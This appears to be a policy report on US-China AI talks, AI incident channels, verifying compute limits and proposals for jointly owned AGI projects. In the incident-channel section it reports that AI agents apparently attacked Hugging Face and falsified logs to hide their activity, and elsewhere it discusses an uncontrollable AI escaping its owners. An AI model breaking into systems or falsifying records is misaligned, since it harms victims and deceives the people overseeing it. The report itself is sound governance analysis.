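Before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

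Beijing confirmed the dialogue but described it differently, stressing the need to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but two days later a Chinese spokesman still called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Washington has shown no interest in giving the UN that role.

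Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The incident channel suits that position because it lets the two governments cooperate without slowing either of them down.

### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the Chinese government's account of Xi and Trump's meeting nine days later, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention testing, the incident channel or military decisions. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action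 plan for their relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI.

The day after the meeting, the US government had not published its own account, The Straits Times reported. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" after returning to Washington, again without giving details.

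Bessent's description of the military understanding is also vague. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that locks onto a tank after losing contact with its pilot might break the first rule but would not break the second. Without a written text, each army can follow whichever version it prefers.

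| Commitment | Where it is written down | What had begun by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI | statements by both governments | preparatory talks in September; the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet | no sign that it was open |
| Humans in military decisions | no joint text; Bessent described it on television | nothing visible |
| "Joint guardrails" | no joint text; Trump described them to reporters | nothing visible |
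| Crisis communication between the armed forces | a memorandum still in preparation | a working group met on 2–3 November |

The military working group is the most concrete item in the table, though it isn't specifically about AI. Pentagon and Chinese officers met in Washington to discuss how to exchange information quickly in a crisis, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

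Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but AI may get little time because they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents and they break into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company has to notice and tell the US government. Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, and someone has to explain it to a Chinese counterpart who understands the technical details and can reach the hospital.

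Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutes.

The United States is not ready to run an incident hotline with Beijing. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fifteen days is far too long for a hotline, and the reports go to California, not to the officials who would be talking to Beijing. Since November 2025, China has required organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules mainly cover attacks on an organisation's own systems.

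Triolo thinks the two countries would probably report cases in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but might overload the channel with minor cases. Under Chan's threshold, an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July might never be reported, because nobody was hurt.

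That attack also shows how slow the first step can be. OpenAI's technical report dates it to 11–13 July, but the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. VOA reports that the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If they had attacked a Chinese company, Beijing could have gone a week without an explanation for an attack from American systems. The victim's government should therefore be able to use the channel to ask questions, without waiting for a warning.

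A newsletter on Chinese AI safety, aisafetychina, quotes a Chinese expert who warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A channel for reporting AI incidents is most useful for preventing that mistake. It is much less useful against deliberate attacks, which Melanie Sisson of Brookings treats as a separate category. A government that had ordered an attack would not report it, and might use the channel to claim it was an accident.

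To explain in a notice how its agents escaped, a company may also have to reveal what its newest model can do or where its security is weak. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but says whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect such information.

A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. According to War on the Rocks, the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Beijing has been more willing to cut contact as a protest. It suspended military hotline contacts in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and in February 2023 its defence minister declined a call after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing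 might be least willing to answer during a crisis over Taiwan, when an AI malfunction would be most dangerous.

### How far the talks could go

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work for the National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

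Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports Triolo's more ambitious proposal for a "crisis management mechanism", with agreed red lines on subjects such as cyber operations, biosecurity and stolen models. Brookings considers this unrealistic for now and instead recommends regular meetings between technical experts, with no bargaining. The expert quoted by aisafetychina also favours narrow steps. She suggests comparing safety tests, rehearsing AI emergencies and agreeing on what technical terms mean.

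The narrow approach is more sensible for the next year, because experts can compare safety tests without much trust between the two governments. But even modest proposals meet suspicion. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who supports talks, says many Chinese scholars see American safety proposals as a trap to slow China down (News Times, *Will Trump and Xi Try to Slow the AI Arms Race*, 2026). They point out that Trump has been loosening the rules at home. The chip restrictions Washington announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting must have strengthened that view.

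### How to check a limit on AI

War on the Rocks notes that the measures agreed in September include no verification or enforcement. The measures forbid nothing, so they hardly need either, but a limit on training would need both.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5. Checking that countries obey the limit would take roughly five steps. An agreement to share AI would need many of the same checks, because chips supplied for a hospital's chatbot can also train a model.

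Each country would declare its large data centres, listing their owners and the number of chips in each. The other side would compare the list with satellite pictures, building permits and electricity use. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them draws about 140 megawatts and is hard to hide. A site with 10,000 draws only 14 megawatts, no more than a large factory uses. Running at 40% of their top speed, those 10,000 chips could repeat Kimi K2.5's final training in 17 days and GPT-5's in about six months.

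To track chips under a larger agreement, factories would record each chip's serial number and owners would report every sale. A server at a known place can also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message, to which the chip replies with a digital signature. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

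Millions of chips are already in use without such a system, and a hidden chip will not respond. China's chips are equivalent to very roughly a million H100s, based on Epoch AI's estimates. If inspectors accounted for 99% of that total, they would still miss the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, enough for the hidden site described above.

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and look at how they are connected. They would also need the right to visit undeclared sites. Both countries already accept international inspections of their chemical industries under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But AI companies would worry about inspectors stealing model weights, and counting chips doesn't reveal what the chips are being used for.

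In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a chip was used for. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would choose chips at random and compare the fingerprints with the records. They could also re-run short stretches of training to see whether the results match.

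If 1% of the declared chips took part in a forbidden run and kept genuine fingerprints, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspectors would need a computer that both sides trusted for the re-runs, and chips whose records the owner could not forge. Existing chips were not designed to keep such records.

Inspectors could instead measure the traffic between chips, because training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering customers' questions does. But developers now do much of their training by having a model produce huge numbers of answers and learn from the good ones. While the model produces those answers, the traffic looks much like ordinary customer use.

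**Protecting insiders.** An engineer may know about a secret training run that satellites can't detect. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned much of what they knew from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious AI dangers to American authorities, but either country could treat a report to the other's inspectors as espionage. An agreement would have to oblige both governments to allow such reports, and it might also need to offer the engineer's family a new home abroad.

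| Step | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring data centres | satellite pictures, permits, electricity records | a reliable way to find small or disguised sites |
| Tracking chips | serial numbers, sales records, optional location software | tamper-proof location checks on all chips |
| Inspecting sites | counting chips and examining their connections | access rules that protect companies' secrets |
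| Checking use | the owner's own logs | records that owners can't forge, and private re-runs |
| Protecting insiders | some national whistleblower laws | protection for reports to foreign or international inspectors |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a review by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent ways in which states could eventually check compliance with an AI agreement, using features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and staff. A cheat would have to beat several of these methods at once, which is encouraging. But most of the technology had yet to be built or tested against people trying to defeat it, so a government could not rely on it today.

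### What nuclear arms control can teach

The Cold War showed that bitter rivals can make useful agreements, and that modest measures can come before large ones, but the process took decades. The hotline opened in 1963, the first limits on long-range missiles followed in 1972, and American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites only in 1988. AI verification would have to develop much faster. Nuclear arms control has also weakened, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

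The comparison with missiles is misleading because a missile has only one purpose, while the same data centre may serve hospitals and train a dangerous model. Missile inspectors mostly had to count, but AI inspectors would also have to know what the machines were computing, which their owners have good commercial reasons to keep secret. Disarmament would also be harder to verify, because a government can show a rival the wreckage of a destroyed missile but can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights.

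A limit on missiles also keeps roughly the same meaning from year to year, whereas a limit on compute weakens as developers find more efficient methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of nearly three every year. If it fell by a factor of three, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would after four years allow a model as capable as one that needed 8 × 10²⁵ at the start, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The two countries would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, and a few researchers in an office are far harder to monitor than a data centre.

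### From talks to a deal: Plan A

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described several possible futures. In Plan A, governments have enough political will for a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and allows perhaps ten years for safety work. Greenblatt thought this unlikely. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also used the name Plan A in its proposal for reaching a deal, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026).

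To get from the current talks to an agreement that strong, the two governments would need to agree on what they fear, then exchange lists of chips and data centres, and then test their inspection methods before accepting limits. Other countries with many chips would also have to join, or developers could move there.

Lack of political will is the biggest obstacle to a larger agreement. Trump rejects global regulation of AI, and many Chinese security scholars expect a trick. A serious accident could make both governments more willing to agree, but it could also lead each to blame the other. The American lead is another obstacle, because China is unlikely to accept a freeze that keeps it behind, and Congress is unlikely to let China catch up first.

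Verification might not be ready even if the leaders wanted a deal, since adding reliable monitoring to millions of chips would take years. The two governments could begin this work now without agreeing to any limit. Each could let the other's experts try out inspection methods in a small data centre that runs only open-weight models, which would have no secret weights to steal. These tests would cost little, and even a failed one would be useful.

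The hardest question is what happens if a country pulls out. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to react. An AI agreement would give much less warning. A country that expelled inspectors and linked a million H100s together could repeat GPT-5's final training in about two days. In practice its chips would be scattered, so the work would take longer, but probably far less than a year. Inspectors could report that the agreement had collapsed, but other countries would have little time to respond unless the agreement had also taken most of the large clusters out of each country's sole control.

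## Could rival countries own advanced AI together?

If an agreement took the largest clusters of chips out of each country's sole control, somebody else would have to run them, perhaps a project that several countries own together. The United States and China are already partners in an experimental fusion reactor in France, so joint ownership between rivals is possible. Advanced AI would be much harder to share, because it has military uses, it already makes money, and either country might hope to win it alone. The most detailed designs for a shared project begin with Europe or America's allies, and China would join later, if at all.

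### A laboratory, an operator or a monopoly

Many people have called for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they mean different things by it. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts for such an organisation and finds no consistent view of its purpose. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos responds to OpenAI's announcement that it had solved a famous problem about the flow of fluids. He wants scientists to organise because he is concerned about the future of science, rather than the race between countries.

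*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a European centre that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. EU countries would found it with close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The four largest American spenders invest as much as the whole budget in less than three weeks. Companies could keep building whatever they liked, so the centre would add a developer to the race without slowing the others.

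*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide satellite network. The United States would own 52%. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

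The project would hire one or more existing developers to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those developers would otherwise attempt. Members would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. That limit is about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-5. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

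In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a single international developer with the exclusive right to build advanced AI. Everyone else would be barred from training above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. MAGIC would work in a guarded site cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore, and would stop building whenever it could not show that the next step was safe. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), also gives MAGIC the job of helping to enforce the ban on its competitors.

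| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Europe and close partners, with a lower tier for others | the US and eight allies; China may buy in | open to all countries |
| Funding | the EU, governments and companies | members invest in proportion to their shares | member states; no budget given |
| Votes | partly weighted by investment | weighted by shares, with two-thirds for major decisions | no rule given |
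| Who holds the weights | the centre, which licenses some models to trusted companies | the founders, each with part of an encrypted copy | the isolated site |
| Outside developers | free to continue | need permission above 10²⁷ operations | banned above 10²⁴ operations |

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, separates inspection from development. An international agency would check that countries regulate frontier AI properly, while the United States and its allies would run a joint project with companies. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason to join. The project would seek agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models in their own partnership.

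Rivals could also agree not to build superintelligence. The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would begin with an executive council of just the United States and China. Either country could veto the recommendations of the treaty's technical staff. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

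Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* also calls for a ban, on the grounds that nobody knows how to control superintelligent systems. Joint ownership would not solve that problem, because an AI that nobody can control could escape from nine governments as easily as from one.

### Atoms, particles, satellites and fusion

Rival countries tried and failed to agree on joint ownership of atomic technology in the 1940s. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The United States then had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Baruch wanted inspections and controls to start before the United States gave up its bombs, and he insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed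 first and refused to give up its veto.

In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949. Under the plan, the Soviet Union, which was behind, would have had to stop before the United States disarmed, and to trust a body in which countries friendly to the United States had most of the votes. MAGIC closely resembles that plan, and China would probably raise the same objections.

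CERN avoided these problems by staying away from work its members might fight over. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Each has one vote, although Germany pays about a fifth of the annual budget of more than a billion Swiss francs. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Chatham House points out that members had to pool money and expertise to build the accelerators. They could do this without giving up a commercial or military advantage. CERN still ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. A frontier AI project could not copy CERN's openness, because it would have to publish its most dangerous models along with the useful ones.

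Intelsat is the closest precedent for joint ownership of a technology that was both profitable and strategic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries founded it in 1964. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use. This gave the United States 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, so at least some Europeans had to agree.

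For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for ever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat's founders reached their agreement two years after Congress passed the law behind the project, and the satellites covered every continent by 1969. They could move quickly because the terms were temporary, and America's allies accepted its dominance in return for a promise to renegotiate. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company. Intelsat lasted until 2001, when its members privatised it. By then, competitors had taken much of its business, and the end of the Cold War had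 removed Washington's political reason for supporting it.

Intelsat was also a way for the United States to compete with the Soviet Union. The US government wanted to reach developing countries first, and it kept the negotiations out of the UN partly because it feared Soviet delays. The rivalry helped create a jointly owned project, but it also kept the Soviet Union out.

ITER, the fusion reactor in France, includes rivals. Its seven partners are the EU, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, mostly by making parts. Each partner has access to the technical knowledge the project produces. The project continued after the United States withdrew in the late 1990s, and the United States rejoined in 2003. It has also continued through the war in Ukraine.

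But the project is slow. When the partners signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to switch the reactor on in 2016. Research is now due to begin in 2034, and the estimated cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. The partners have stayed partly because commercial fusion power is still far off, so none of them gives up an early victory by sharing. They are also free to run their own fusion projects, and China has a large one. If the partners in a joint AI project were equally free to run their own, the project would spread the cost of research but would not end the race.

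### Who can block a decision

Suppose the United States has 40% of the votes in a joint project, China has 25% and seven other countries have 5% each.

| Who votes yes | Share | Two-thirds rule | 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China only | 65% | fails | fails |
| US, China and three others | 80% | passes | passes |
| US and all seven others | 75% | passes | fails |
| China and all seven others | 60% | fails | fails |

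Under a two-thirds rule, only the United States can block a decision alone. Under an 80% rule, China can too, because everyone else together has only 75% of the votes.

China's veto makes deadlock more likely. If the seven smaller members support every proposal, and the United States and China each independently support 70%, the two-thirds rule passes 70% of proposals and the 80% rule passes 49%. If the two powers tend to oppose each other's ideas, the 80% rule could pass as few as 40%.

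How much a deadlock between members matters depends on what the project does in the meantime. If starting a training run takes 80% of the votes, deadlock means waiting, which is fairly safe as long as no outsider is catching up. But if stopping a run takes 80%, deadlock lets a dangerous run continue. A sensible charter would therefore require a large majority to start a run and only a small minority to stop one. But a member could then threaten to stop the project to win a dispute about something else, such as tariffs.

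Forethought's design would give China less power than this example does. Even if China bought all 23% of the shares on sale, it could not block a two-thirds decision alone. America's allies would get more protection, because major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight.

The founders' rule matters because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the 10% set aside for outside countries didn't vote either, the United States would cast 52 of the remaining 67 votes, or 78%. Without the founders' rule, it could then pass any two-thirds vote alone. The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal includes the two-thirds vote but not the founders' rule, an omission that would be a serious mistake in a real treaty.

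### Who would hold the weights

Votes do little to protect members if one of them can seize the computers. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power outside the United States and giving every founder access to a switch that shuts down the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would require the agreement of six of the nine founders.

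Cryptographers have known how to split a key in this way since 1979. The key is the height at which a secret curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder receives a different point on the curve. If the curve is a random polynomial of degree five, any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, but five can learn nothing about it.

Encrypting a model's weights protects a stored copy much better than a model in use. The chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building may find a way to copy them. Some chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, but a government that held the machines would have plenty of time to attack them. Shutting down the data centre would not help once somebody had made a copy.

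A joint project would also need legal protection. An export order like the one on Fable 5 could bar the other owners' staff from a data centre in Texas, so the treaty would have to forbid such orders.

A forum commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project with several members could keep its technology from spreading. Splitting the weights and limiting what each member can access would partly address this concern. Petropoulos and colleagues would give full members access to the most sensitive models and let partial members use only less sensitive ones through the cloud.

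Methods are harder to protect because researchers remember them when they go home. MAGIC would divide its researchers into groups that each knew only part of the work, and would check results before sharing them, even with members. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that this secrecy and centralisation could hold back research. The secrecy could also make the project less attractive to China, which would gain little from joining if its scientists were kept out of the important work.

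### Would one project be too powerful?

A project with a monopoly on advanced AI would give the people who run it enormous power. Forethought replies that a coalition is safer than a single government, because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests checks inside the organisation, including special auditors, a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and a plan for responding if insiders try to seize power. The auditors would need the authority to stop work, or managers could ignore them.

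This reply is convincing if the alternative is an American government project, but much weaker if it is several well-regulated companies, which can expose one another's mistakes and offer customers a choice. Forethought admits that concentration of power is one of its main reservations about its own plan. That objection hardly applies to a European research centre that leaves everybody else free to compete, but such a centre does nothing to slow a race.

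### Buying or binding the companies

Governments would struggle to afford to buy the leading developers. Anthropic alone was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed, about 40 times the proposed budget of the European centre. Forethought proposes that the project hire companies instead, let them buy non-voting shares, and use the ban on outside training to stop them from competing with it.

Governments did something similar with satellites. In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, planned its own satellite system. The system would mainly have served rich countries, but the US government wanted to win support in poor ones. Congress instead created COMSAT, divided its shares equally between communications companies and the public, and let the president appoint three of its 15 directors.

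AT&T was easier to sideline than today's AI companies would be, because it needed the government to launch its satellites, while AI companies can train models without government help. They also have huge computing contracts to pay for, though if they were banned from training advanced models, they could still use much of that capacity to serve customers. They would probably accept such a ban only if the law applied to all of them and the joint project paid them well.

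### What would make the leader join

Forethought thinks the United States might join to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. If the largest training run costs $1 trillion by 2030, as Forethought's projection suggests, the eight other founders would contribute $150 billion between them. They could also put pressure on the United States; the Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that chip factories need. Forethought accepts that such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to act differently if they believe AGI is close.

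These are reasons for Washington to work with the Netherlands and Japan, but not with Beijing. The most valuable thing China could offer is to stop racing, and Washington would need reliable inspections to believe it.

The two governments are now organising rival groups. According to Financial Express' *US vs China AI race enters new phase*, Reuters reported in August 2026 that Washington was preparing to tell dozens of countries they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's framework. Kazakhstan had joined both. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that the United States and 16 other countries endorsed wider access to advanced computing for researchers, which is a much more modest kind of sharing than joint ownership.

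Proposals that include both powers mostly concern oversight. In May, OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In *Foreign Affairs* in December, Robert Trager of Oxford University sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI and instead proposes an international body to set standards.

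An invented example shows what could persuade Washington to join a shared project. Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to the United States and losing is worth nothing. If it goes alone, it has an 80% chance of winning the race. The race carries a 15% risk of disaster, whoever wins. A joint project cuts that risk to 5% and gives the United States 40% of the benefits, and it is certain to succeed unless disaster strikes. Before counting the harm from a disaster, going alone is worth 0.8 × 0.85 × 100 = 68, and joining is worth 0.4 × 0.95 × 100 = 38. Each row below changes one assumption.

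| Situation | Value of going alone | Value of joining | Joining is better if a disaster costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68 | 38 | 300 |
| The lead disappears, leaving a 50% chance of winning | 42.5 | 38 | 45 |
| The risk of racing doubles to 30% | 56 | 38 | 72 |
| AI costs 40 to build, and joining means paying 40% of that | 28 | 22 | 60 |

Under the starting assumptions, Washington would join only if it thought a disaster would be more than three times as bad as victory would be good. A smaller lead, greater danger or higher costs would each make joining far more attractive.

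China, by contrast, would join even if it ignored the danger. With a 20% chance of winning alone, going alone is worth 17 to it, while a quarter of the joint project is worth about 24. If China caught up, going alone would be worth 42.5, and a quarter would no longer be enough unless it thought a disaster would be nearly twice as bad as victory would be good. China might therefore want a larger share just as the United States became willing to join.

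Intelsat's members planned for changes in their relative strength by promising to renegotiate, and Forethought proposes that a joint AGI project do the same within five years of AGI's arrival. In 1964 everybody expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, so its allies could count on a stronger bargaining position later. But a country that controlled most of the world's AGI for five years might not need to bargain. Members with smaller shares would be safer if they settled the later terms before the project began training its AI.
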